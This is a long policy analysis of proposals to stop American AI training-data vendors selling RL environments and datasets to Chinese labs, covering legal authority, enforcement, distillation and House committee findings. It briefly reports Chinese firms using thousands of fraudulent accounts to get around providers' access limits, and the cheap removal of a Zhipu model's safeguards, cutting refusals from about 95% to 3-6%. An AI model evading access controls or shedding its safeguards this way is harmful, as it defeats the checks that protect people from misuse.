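The Justice Department faced the same objection over personal data and gave two answers. It reads the exemption as covering only expressive material, which leaves out data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". It also relies on an exception to the exemption for material that does not fully exist at the time of the deal. One of its examples is an agreement to create a dataset to a Chinese buyer's specifications.

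Dagher would use this exception by aiming the rule at data sold as a service and designed to a customer's specifications. He says the current restrictions have the same legal basis, but this is only partly right, because the department also relies heavily on its view that personal data is not expressive.

The difference matters because a rule limited to custom work would miss sales of ready-made datasets, and vendors could get around it by building datasets first and looking for Chinese customers afterwards. If the rule covered ready-made datasets as well, the government would have to show that they are not expressive. It should be able to show this for an accounting simulator and its verifiers, but doing so for a thousand legal memos written by lawyers would be much harder.

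Export law has long treated the same text differently depending on what a computer can do with it. Under BIS's rules, a printed book of encryption code is not subject to export control, but the same code in electronic form is. This distinction gives the government a stronger argument for restricting software than for restricting memos, which computers can't run.

The First Amendment would remain a problem even if the Berman Amendment did not apply. The Justice Department defended its rule on personal data by comparing it to laws on the sale of credit information, marketing lists and telephone customers' records, which courts have upheld. Those laws protect the people described in the data. The comparison would not help much with an accounting environment, which does not describe any real person, so the government would have to rely on national security instead. It would still have a reasonable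 case if the restriction on sales applied to training products regardless of the opinions they contained.

Another dispute is over who interprets IEEPA. One commenter told the department that courts no longer had to accept its definition of informational materials after Loper Bright, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that reduced judges' deference to agencies. The department replied in the Federal Register that Congress had expressly given the executive branch power to define IEEPA's terms, and that its own reading was also the best one. A company like AfterQuery, with a large Chinese business at stake, would have good reason to test that position in court.

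### Could anyone enforce it?

A dataset is much easier to smuggle than a chip. Dagher concedes that some data would reach China anyway, but he notes that smugglers also move chips and nobody concludes that the United States should sell China its best ones. He would consider it a gain if Chinese labs had to use more of their scarce computing power and labour to make data themselves.

The comparison with chips overstates how much smuggling would undermine restrictions on data. Every lab in China could train on copies of one smuggled dataset, whereas a smuggled chip can run in only one data centre at a time. But a set of tasks loses its value once a model can pass nearly all of them, while a chip stays useful for years. Labs would have to keep smuggling new tasks, without the vendor's help in finding what their models still cannot do.

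Dagher also argues that the trade is easy to police because vendors have only a handful of well-known customers. That is true of the large vendors, but the argument is weaker for the dozens of small startups that sell environments, since one Chinese contract could be a large part of a startup's business.

Informants might help. Dagher points out that vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors, and cites a law that pays people who report IEEPA violations 10 to 30% of the penalties the government collects, from a $300 million fund. IEEPA allows civil penalties of up to twice a transaction's value, so a $2 million contract could lead to a $4 million penalty and a reward of $400,000 to $1.2 million. That is a strong incentive, but most contractors are unlikely to know where their work goes, because vendors keep their customers' names secret. The useful informants would be the much smaller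 number of salespeople, engineers and managers who deal with the customers.

A new rule that copied the existing program's structure would also leave gaps. DOJ counts a foreign branch of an American company as a US person, but not a subsidiary organized under foreign law. A vendor could set up a Singapore subsidiary that hired its own experts and sold their work to China. The rule would not directly apply to the subsidiary, though Americans who knowingly directed its sales could still be liable. A Chinese lab's subsidiary organized in California would normally count as a US person, so the vendor could sell to it, but the subsidiary would break the law by passing the data to its parent. Dagher's ownership checks would help here if they covered American customers as well as foreign ones.

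### The export-control alternative

The government could restrict many of the same sales without declaring a new emergency, by adding more labs to the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote without asking for public comments. Every American vendor would then need a licence to send that company unpublished software, as vendors already do for Zhipu. These controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than IEEPA, so the Berman Amendment would not be an obstacle, although the First Amendment still could be.

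This would be quick, but requiring a licence for all American items would disrupt much more of Alibaba's or Tencent's business than their purchases of training data, and Beijing would probably retaliate. It would also remain unclear how the rules apply to remote access and to demonstrations sold without software.

BIS could write a narrower rule by adding RL environments to the control list and requiring a licence to send them to China. It has been reluctant to control AI software this way. Cremean argues that most such controls would not work, partly because so much of the software is publicly available. Under the 2018 act, officials considering a control on an emerging technology must weigh how far other countries have developed the technology, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread.

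Cremean's objection is weaker for private training data, whose value to a vendor depends on people not being able to download it. The harm to American development would probably also be modest, because Mercor depends little on Chinese labs. Foreign availability is the hardest of the three considerations to judge, because Chinese labs think poorly of their domestic vendors but build many environments themselves.

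## October 2026: the report and its argument

Seven weeks after Dagher published his proposal, Christensen wrote that the CASE report gave two warnings, one about national security and one about technological leadership. The report's full text does not seem to be available online, so it is unclear who wrote, published or paid for it, what evidence it used and what it recommended. It is also unclear whether "CASE" is an organization's initials or part of a title.

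Townhall's keywords for the article include "federal contractors", "Chinese military tech", "AI arms race" and "technology exports". Websites choose keywords to attract searches, so these are only a rough guide to the report's contents. They resemble King's August story, in which McCaul objected that American companies "package up our best human expertise" and sell it to firms tied to the Chinese military. Dagher had already made the argument about technological leadership in September. Both warnings were familiar by late October, so anything new must have been in the report's evidence or recommendations.

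The report seems to have had little influence. EconoTimes relied on Forbes and ChinaTalk when it reviewed the evidence on 11 November. Fenkell, writing for Scale AI in December, cited two House committees but not the CASE report, although it would have suited his argument. It would help to know who paid for the report, because restricting sales would hurt vendors such as AfterQuery and benefit competitors that already turn away Chinese customers.

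### What the two warnings depend on

Whatever evidence the report offered, its warnings are right only if several other claims are true, and the public support for those claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Warning that needs it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| American vendors sell training data to Chinese labs | Both | Strong |
| The data makes the labs' models noticeably better | Both | Moderate |
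| The labs could not get equally good data elsewhere | Both | Weak for coding, moderate for law and finance |
| The Chinese military benefits from the better models | Security | Plausible but indirect |
| The better models narrow the American lead | Leadership | Likely, but by an unknown amount |

Anyone who wants to stop the sales also has to believe that they do more harm than good to the United States.

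In December, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, strengthened the evidence for the sales by confirming that the company has Chinese customers. He said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова, citing Forbes. Forbes had earlier put the share at about 2% for the second quarter. 茄子 reports that Mercor expected its annualized revenue to rise from $2 billion in June to $2.8 billion by the end of the year. If Chinese sales had stayed level, that growth would have reduced their share only to about 1.4%. So unless revenue grew much faster than planned, either Mercor sold less to China after June or the two percentages cover different periods.

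Mercor's experiments with GLM and Qwen are decent evidence that a couple of thousand tasks can improve a Chinese model's office work. But nobody has publicly traced a released model's gains to a purchased dataset, and vendors may not be selling Chinese labs their best material. Dagher takes the high price of exclusive data as a sign of how much an AI lab gains from data its competitors lack. He has a point, since a lab that pays four or five times the ordinary price must think keeping a dataset from its rivals is worth at least three or four times the ordinary price. But American labs can therefore already keep data out of China by paying for exclusivity, and they presumably do for the data they value most. The ready-made datasets that vendors resell are mostly ones no American lab wanted badly enough to buy outright.

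The resold data may still be harmful. An American lab pays only for its own advantage, so if keeping a dataset out of China would also help the lab's American competitors or the US military, no single buyer has a reason to pay for those benefits. This is a standard economic argument for government intervention, and probably the best reason not to leave the matter to private contracts.

The security warning also depends on a link between the purchased data and the Chinese military. The military has asked for several labs' models by name, but no public evidence connects purchased American data to a tool it uses.

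The warning about American leadership is easier to support, because almost any improvement in Chinese models narrows the American lead if American models stay the same. Fenkell writes that sales to Chinese labs naturally contribute to narrowing it. He is probably right, but he doesn't estimate by how much, and US officials put more weight on another cause. The joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China released in November attributes much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models. In the same finding, the committees add that American firms are helping to supply training data. If distillation does explain much of China's progress, less of it can be due to purchased data.

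### What the United States gains from the sales

The trade brings in little money by national standards. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. If other vendors do the same, about $335 million of $500 million in Chinese spending goes to contractors, and the vendors keep about $165 million for salaries, computing and profit. Both amounts halve if the total is nearer $250 million, and some of the money goes to contractors who live abroad. Because so little money is at stake, supporters of a restriction do not have to show that the sales do enormous harm.

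The sales may also provide useful information about Chinese models. A vendor can tell from a lab's orders what its models cannot yet do, and a vendor that tests its verifiers on a customer's model learns where that model fails. American officials could learn a good deal if vendors shared this, but there is no public sign that they do. If Chinese labs bought only from Chinese vendors, American vendors would lose this information.

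American users of Chinese models also benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States has no competitive alternative at the same price and performance. If Mercor's tasks improved Qwen, an American company that runs Qwen on its own computers gets a better product. The committees see this use as a danger in itself. They compare it to small American carriers' use of Huawei telecoms equipment, which the carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. On that view, better Chinese models would help users today but deepen American dependence and cause harm later.

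### Could Chinese labs replace the data?

The damage done by a sale depends on what the lab would have used instead. Mercor's training raised GLM 4.7's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%, a gain of 21.9 percentage points, but the comparison was with no extra training. If a Chinese lab could have reached 20% with tasks it wrote itself, the American tasks would have added only 6.6 points. If its own tasks would have got it to 8%, the American tasks would have added 18.6. It would be more informative than most of the evidence in this debate to compare the same model trained on American tasks, on Chinese tasks and on distilled answers, all at the same cost, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

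#### Making it in-house

Labs can extract coding tasks from GitHub cheaply, so a ban on American coding environments would probably have little effect on them. Tasks in law or finance need people, though perhaps not very many. Foody's pricing example assumes that each task takes an expert ten hours. At that rate, the 1,928 tasks Mercor used to train Qwen would take about 19,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for eleven people. If half of the reported $500 million went on environment tasks at $2,000 each, it bought 125,000 tasks. Replacing them all would take around 700 people working full time for a year, and Baidu's labelling hubs alone employ thousands.

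Money is not much of an obstacle either. 虎嗅网 puts Moonshot's valuation at $50 billion, and the average reported spending of $83 million per lab is less than 0.2% of that. Even if making the data in-house cost twice as much as buying it, Moonshot could probably raise the difference.

Finding the right people is harder. Eleven lawyers could not write good tasks in banking, medicine and chip design, and Mercor used 256 professionals for a published suite of only 480 tasks. The estimate of ten hours also leaves out most of the checking. Dagher quotes Auriel Wright, a former reinforcement learning researcher at Google, who said researchers do not want broken environments because they make models worse. A lab's first attempts at a bond-trading environment could easily have that effect.

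Dagher also relies on Lambert's impression that China had "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. He leaves out that, as Lambert learned, labs make many of their environments themselves as a result. Dagher's fallback argument, that making the data would use up scarce computing power and labour, is more convincing, because generating tasks and testing verifiers both require running models many times. But this would only slow the labs down.

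#### Buying from Chinese vendors

虎嗅网 says that Alibaba and Tencent, two of the reported buyers of American data, were in talks to join a funding round of about $300 million for UniPat, a Chinese alternative to the American suppliers. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, had worked on both model training and training material for Alibaba's Qwen, so he knows what at least one large customer wants. Investors are also competing for stakes in startups such as Copula Lab and Humanlaya, some of which are reportedly approaching valuations of $2 billion.

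The article places this boom six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's. That lag is in funding, and the lag in quality could be longer or shorter. Either way, Chinese labs may not need the newest and hardest material.

Chinese data is not obviously cheaper. A complete recording of someone doing a piece of office work sells for about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500), while most American environment tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. The products differ, because a recording shows one way to do a job, while a task comes with a verifier that can score thousands of attempts. But if Chinese prices are already this high, American vendors can compete on more than price.

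High prices are also attracting new suppliers. The founder of a profitable Chinese app told 虎嗅网 that he had asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading. The friend suggested that he give up on products and sell data, and he was tempted. Small apps like his could provide some of the behavioural data that Tencent and other big platforms keep to themselves.

Quality is a more serious problem. The article relays reports of companies buying test questions to inflate their scores, and of experts putting their names on machine-generated data. Some of this is normal in an industry growing so quickly, and American vendors have also had trouble with contractors who use chatbots. Buyers' tests should weed out the worst vendors over time, and an American ban would give the rest more customers and more practice.

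#### Foreign vendors and middlemen

An American ban would not apply to Appen, the Australian company that already works for Chinese developers. New competitors could open in Singapore or London and recruit the same experts, most of whom are freelancers who could work for any vendor. An experienced manager could also leave an American vendor to start one elsewhere. How long this would take depends on how quickly the new companies could master quality control, which is also what makes in-house production difficult. If Washington persuaded its allies to adopt similar rules, Chinese labs would have fewer other suppliers.

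A lab that specifically wanted American data could buy it through a middleman. For a ready-made dataset, the lab would get the same files and pay extra only for the middleman's risk. Custom work would suffer more, because a vendor can hardly keep testing a customer's model through a front company without learning, or at least suspecting, whose model it is.

If a ban stopped labs from buying datasets, some might turn to stolen data, such as the files taken from Mercor in March. Kannegieter points to existing government help that could reduce this risk, including an FBI programme that assesses companies' vulnerability to espionage. That help would be more important under a ban, because stolen datasets would become more valuable to these labs.

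#### Distilling more

Distillation is the substitute Chinese labs already use on the largest scale. Helen Toner (2026), of Georgetown's CSET, explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April why it appeals to developers, who favour methods that can produce large volumes of training data automatically. She cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By comparison, $500 million would buy 250,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Distillation clearly provides the larger quantity, though a single exchange usually contains much less than a task.

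On the day Dagher's article appeared, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory about six Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' approach. If the agencies are right, most of the six could lose access to American vendors and still keep their main source of improvement.

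The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The list did not include Tencent or ByteDance, whose executives were the source of the $500 million estimate. Alibaba apparently finds it worthwhile both to take data from American models and to buy it. In June, according to Caixin Global (2026), Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, and ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba has also bought environments from Mercor. The list may reflect a split between rich companies that buy data and others that take it, but Alibaba would be an exception.

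Distilled answers can replace expert demonstrations fairly well, but they are a poor replacement for environments. Suppose a lab has bought 1,000 accounting tasks with verifiers. It can have Claude attempt each task several times, keep only the attempts that the verifier passes, and train its own model to copy them. The purchased tasks make distillation more useful because they supply realistic problems and a way to discard wrong answers. Without them, the lab has to invent the problems and use another model to judge the answers, which lets more mistakes through. After distillation, the lab can use the same purchased tasks for RL, where its model might eventually do better than the one it copied.

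Stronger models can also write the tasks and verifiers, as Zhipu had models do for GLM-4.5. This substitute will improve as models do. It works best where software can check the result, whereas an error in a legal rubric is harder to catch.

A ban on sales would probably lead to more distillation. Dagher's own sources support this, since he cites CNAS for the view that Chinese labs harvest American outputs because their domestic data industry is immature. He would presumably want to restrict both. In June the White House told government agencies to work with companies against malicious distillation, according to Caixin Global. If that effort succeeds, Chinese labs will rely more on purchased data and a sales ban will have more effect, whereas if it fails, distillation will give them a cheap way to replace part of the lost data.

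A ban would probably set Chinese labs back by some months in fields such as law, finance and medicine, and hardly at all in ordinary coding. This estimate is uncertain, but the labs have many partial substitutes, so a permanent loss of ability seems unlikely. The importance of a few months' delay depends on what the labs would have done in that time. A delay in financial modelling would mostly hurt the lab commercially, while a delay in finding software flaws could give defenders time to fix some of them.

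### The case against restricting sales

Vendors have said little in public to defend the trade. Foody says that Chinese customers provide less than 1% of Mercor's revenue and that Mercor is not helping them copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The small share of revenue does not show that the sales are harmless, because 1% of $2 billion in revenue is $20 million, enough for 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each. That is about five times as many tasks as Mercor used to improve Qwen. The planned Asian office that Osawa reported also suggests that Mercor expects the business to grow.

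His second point addresses an accusation that critics would have to prove separately, because a vendor can improve a Chinese model without passing on anything that belongs to OpenAI. The two can be hard to separate, however. If a vendor used Claude to generate part of a dataset and sold the dataset to a Chinese lab, the lab would be distilling Claude indirectly, perhaps without knowing it. No public evidence shows that Mercor has done this. To answer the accusation fully, a vendor could let an outside auditor check where its datasets came from.

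Fenkell also worries about the labs' secrets, writing that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it and shows where American capabilities are heading. This is a strong objection to reselling custom work or close imitations of it, but it applies much less to an accounting environment that a vendor designed on its own for general sale. Even then, a Chinese lab might learn something from the vendor's product range, which presumably reflects what American customers have been asking for.

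Fenkell rejects the view of data as a commodity that companies sell "to whoever is buying". The best argument for that view is stronger than he suggests. Most American exports to China help Chinese companies become more productive, and governments normally restrict them only when the military risk is specific, so it would be odd to restrict an accounting exercise. The counterargument is that a general-purpose model can use what it learns in one field in others. Zhipu found some transfer of this kind between agent tasks in its experiments with GLM-4.5, but there is little evidence that practice at accounting makes a model much better at military tasks.

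Chinese state media also bring up the small sums. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a Global Times article in People's Daily that appeared two days after McCaul's remarks, points out that China provided only about 2% of one vendor's quarterly revenue. The headline attributes the pressure on vendors to American anxiety. That may describe the mood in Washington fairly, but officials can be anxious and still be right. Beijing is also an awkward critic of American limits because it is reportedly interested in limiting exports of training data itself.

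Sean Cai's objection, that a restriction would hurt American open-source AI, is more substantial. The House committees found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model. Smaller American labs need affordable data to build one, and Chinese purchases help pay for the ready-made datasets these labs buy. Suppose a dataset costs $3 million to make and six labs pay $600,000 each, or $3.6 million in total. If two of the six are Chinese and can no longer buy it, the other four pay only $2.4 million. The vendor must then either not make the dataset or charge at least $750,000, a 25% increase that would be painful for a small lab.

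This matters less if other customers replace the Chinese ones, as Mercor expects. According to 茄子, it told investors that AI startups and large companies would bring in more revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028, and its fundraising material lists Citi and the payments company Ramp as customers. That forecast comes from a company trying to raise money, and a bank may want to test models more than train them. But if Washington wants American open models, it could subsidize their training data directly, which would help them more reliably than leaving Chinese labs to share the cost.

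Hovde's concern about foreign vendors taking over the market is harder to answer, since each contract an American vendor refuses helps a company like UniPat. Supporters of a restriction can reply that investors and officials in China are already building a domestic industry, whatever American vendors do. A ban would speed this up, perhaps by a lot, but it would also deny Chinese labs some good data while their own vendors are weakest. Most of its benefits would therefore come early, and many of its drawbacks later.

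Large American technology companies have made a related argument about distillation. Caixin Global reports that on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods of developing models with unauthorized ways of acquiring data. The letter took no position on data vendors, but buying a dataset from the company that made it is plainly authorized. If a ban led Chinese labs to take data through fraudulent accounts instead of buying it, the United States would lose a trade it could monitor and face more of the activity it is trying to stop.

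Many of these objections are weaker against a narrower rule. A restriction on cyberattack data alone, for instance, would leave most of the vendors' Chinese revenue intact and hardly affect a startup that sells banking tasks. Chinese labs could still make this data themselves, but few people would defend Tencent's right to buy it from an American company.

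## November and December 2026: what Congress and the government did

On 20 November two committees of the House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, released "Beijing's AI Playbook", a report mostly about why American companies use Chinese AI models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months examining the question. The report has five findings, and the second half of the third is that American firms help supply the data that trains those models.

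### The companies the committees questioned

The chairmen announced the investigation on 29 April in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which singled out models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and in late July to the delivery company DoorDash. According to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they wanted to know where the models came from, what data and techniques the developers had used to train them, and whether unauthorized distillation had improved them.

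The question about data could have led to the data vendors, but the three companies were unlikely to know the answer. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. A company that downloads Qwen without dealing with Alibaba has no special knowledge of where Alibaba buys its training tasks.

All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff. The House Committee on Homeland Security adds that the committees received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. It lists no data vendor among the companies that provided documents. Records from Mercor, Surge, AfterQuery and Turing would have largely settled how much Chinese labs spend and what they buy.

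The committees learned a lot about who uses Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one could take six months, though it could end most of its other uses almost immediately.

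Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer identified the base model. If SemiAnalysis was right that Surge sold environments to Moonshot, American training data may have helped train a Chinese model that was then used in an American coding product, though nobody has shown that this base model was trained on such data.

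Most of the other findings concern this dependence. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the investigation, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen also accuse Beijing of using low prices and state support to make other countries dependent on these models.

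### The evidence behind Finding 3

The first half of Finding 3 is that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. The committees rely for this on the advisory that the NSA, the FBI and CISA published on 8 September. For the second half, they cite Forbes's figure of about $500 million a year. Bot Mutiny notes that they present the figure as reported and do not confirm it.

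The number has therefore gained no support by appearing in a House report, and still rests on what two entrepreneurs told Forbes.

The committees may have offered more evidence in the body of the finding. Bot Mutiny's account is based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, and the detailed discussion of Finding 3 starts on page 20. But that discussion is only about two pages long, compared with seven for the finding on Beijing's strategy. It is unclear whether the committees cite the CASE report there. They began their investigation six months before Townhall covered the CASE report, so that report cannot have prompted their work, although it might have influenced what they wrote about vendors.

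The first half of the finding is better supported, but it is also a bigger claim. The three agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. That describes how the companies work but does not measure how much of their models' improvement comes from distillation. A lab could rely on distilled answers throughout its training and still get a large part of its gains from better algorithms, more computing power or its own RL environments.

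The word "apparent" is also odd because the chairmen's foreword, if accurate, shows that the progress is real, whoever first developed the abilities. The chairmen write that an American developer found Zhipu's newest open model able to build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committees put the cost of removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards at $4,400, after which it refused only 3 to 6% of harmful requests, down from about 95%.

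### What the chairmen recommended

The 12 recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information, penalizing "illicit extraction", and setting lasting rules with allies. Selling training data to a lab such as Tencent is mostly legal, so it does not fit naturally under "illicit extraction".

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, describes the main proposals. The chairmen want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for tracing where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. None of the proposals she describes concerns data vendors, but IANS reports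 that the chairmen urged scrutiny of the vendors' sales.

Scrutiny could mean anything from a hearing to a licensing rule, which is much vaguer than what the chairmen want for the models. Like McCaul's condition, the proposed rule on contract work would make federal business depend on a company's dealings with Chinese AI, but it applies to companies that use Chinese models rather than those that help improve them. It would bar a Pentagon vendor from using Qwen on Pentagon work, but not from selling Alibaba the tasks that make Qwen better.

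Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash did not immediately respond to Smalley. Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told her that companies focused on the bottom line will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. He was talking about companies that buy AI, but vendors face a similar temptation when a Chinese lab offers to pay for a dataset that already exists.

The two Republican chairmen wrote the report, and it is unclear what their Democratic colleagues think of Finding 3. Leading Democrats have taken a hard line at least on chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants legislation to keep "advanced AI technology" from China. That phrase is broad enough to include RL environments, but she was responding to a scandal over chips.

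### Taking answers and buying them

The House Select Committee on China's April report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, covered both legal and illegal means of acquiring technology, according to the committee's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Finding 3 covers both means of acquiring training data.

The September advisory describes the first route. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies say six Chinese companies obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The first stage of training a large model uses trillions of tokens, so the models' answers were probably most useful in post-training, which data vendors also supply data for.

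The advisory followed several narrower accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In July the White House's science and technology director said Moonshot might have run a secret platform for distilling American models.

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports two of the methods in the advisory. The companies sent requests through several channels to gain unauthorized access, which violated the American providers' terms of use. They also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

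The second method shows that the difference between distillation and a purchase is the seller's consent, since an American company is paid either way. Suppose a Beijing lab wants 10,000 worked answers to accounting problems. It could buy Claude subscriptions through intermediaries, divide the questions among the accounts and save the answers. Anthropic would collect the subscription fees, but it doesn't want to help train a competitor and would close the accounts if it found out. The lab could instead order the answers from a vendor, which would agree to the lab's use of them.

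Distillation is easier for the government to take on than data sales, though not necessarily easier to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason to look for suspicious accounts, close them and tell officials what they found. In a data sale, both parties want the deal and neither has a reason to report it, so the government would have to restrict what Americans may sell. It is also harder to identify who is harmed by a data sale. A lab whose model is distilled can complain that someone copied its work, but any harm from a data sale falls on the buyer's American competitors or on national security.

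China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the next day and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's AI development to technological self-reliance. The documented purchases from American vendors don't fit that description very well, although a largely self-reliant industry can still import some of what it needs.

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers all over the world use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. The ministry said the accusations had no legal basis and promised countermeasures if Washington used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence.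 Chan found the advisory more detailed than earlier American accusations, but a detailed accusation can still leave out the underlying records.

The ministry's main argument doesn't address the agencies' objection. The agencies had accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, and objected to the companies' unauthorized access to American models. The argument would work better as a defence of the data trade, in which American companies knowingly sell their own products to Chinese customers. The ministry also threatened countermeasures, and Beijing might well respond in the same way if Washington banned those sales.

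### Bills, agencies and vendors by early December

The annual defence bill would be a natural place for McCaul's condition, since Congress created the Pentagon's 1260H list in an earlier one. It is unclear whether he or anyone else has proposed adding it. In *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, the Washington Sun (December 2026) reported that Congress was considering tighter controls on chips in this year's bill. If the condition does not pass, either in the bill or separately, before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again.

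The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. This is similar to the chairmen's first recommendation. If American companies switched to American models, Chinese labs would have fewer users in the United States, but they could still buy American training data.

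The executive branch could restrict data sales without waiting for Congress, as Dagher had proposed in September. It is also unclear whether the Justice Department or BIS is working on such a rule.

In December, Mercor was still defending its Chinese business and Scale AI was still advertising its refusal to take any. AfterQuery and Surge keep their customers secret, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether either had stopped selling to Chinese labs. A private decision to stop would do little to reassure a lawmaker like McCaul, so a vendor that wanted credit for stopping would have to announce the policy and let someone check it.

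### What the rule on rented chips shows

Chips received far more attention than data that autumn, and the government did act on them. According to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology during the 11 days that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was out of his job over a scandal involving a customer. The rule took effect on 19 November.

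The rule closes the gap that had let Chinese labs rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) explains that advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The government has restricted a service by attaching conditions to the equipment that provides it. For example, a data centre company in Malaysia that relies on advanced Nvidia chips cannot easily get them elsewhere, so a rule about the chips can also limit whom the company serves.

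The same method would not work well for a data vendor that hosts an RL environment for a Chinese lab, because the vendor can run a copy of an accounting program on ordinary computers without exporting anything. A team of lawyers writing legal tasks does not need controlled equipment either. To restrict these services, the government would have to regulate them directly.

A threshold would also be harder to set for training data than for computing power, which officials can measure before deciding how much is "significant". The amount of data is a much less useful measure because quality and subject are so important. A threshold of 5,000 tasks, for example, would have exempted the 1,928 tasks that considerably improved Qwen's office work in Mercor's experiment, but covered a large order of simple chatbot ratings. A rule that covered any amount of data on finding software flaws would make more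 sense than one based on volume alone.

Hosting has one advantage for the government, however. A lab that has downloaded a dataset can keep using it after the vendor stops selling, but if an environment stays on the vendor's servers, the vendor can shut off access at any time. The vendor also has a record of what the lab's model trained on. Data centres can cut off a Chinese lab's computing power just as immediately. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

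Unless Washington wanted to ban the trade altogether, it might therefore prefer vendors to host environments rather than ship them. Export law may already encourage vendors to do so when the customer is on the Entity List, as Zhipu is.

Enforcing any of this would be difficult, as the older chip controls have shown, and datasets would be even harder to stop than chips. ChinaTechNews puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

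### National security or commercial rivalry?

Some critics doubt that security is the main reason for any of these restrictions. In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) argues that "national security" is often a vague name for protecting American economic dominance from Chinese competition. He asks why the government should interfere when an American company wants to sell chips to a willing Chinese buyer.

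His best evidence is two statements from Washington, neither of them mainly about weapons. A 2025 congressional report described the aims of chip controls as sustaining US leadership and "slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". In September Chuck Schumer, now the incoming Senate majority leader, defended restrictions on chips and manufacturing equipment as the best way to "outcompete China".

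Wilkins writes about chips, but his argument applies at least as well to data. Chips are scarce and can run any model, including a military one, while an accounting exercise mainly helps a model do accounting. The CASE report warned about technological leadership as well as security, according to Christensen, so it apparently did not hide the competitive motive. A ban on sales would help OpenAI and Anthropic against their Chinese competitors even if it made no difference to the Chinese military.

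The House report raises both commercial and security concerns. The chairmen complain about low prices, market share and state subsidies, which are common complaints in trade disputes, but they also cite the Chinese military's requests for these models and its visits to Zhipu. Their argument about dependence falls between the two. Huawei's low prices were likewise a commercial matter until its equipment was in networks that the government considered vulnerable.

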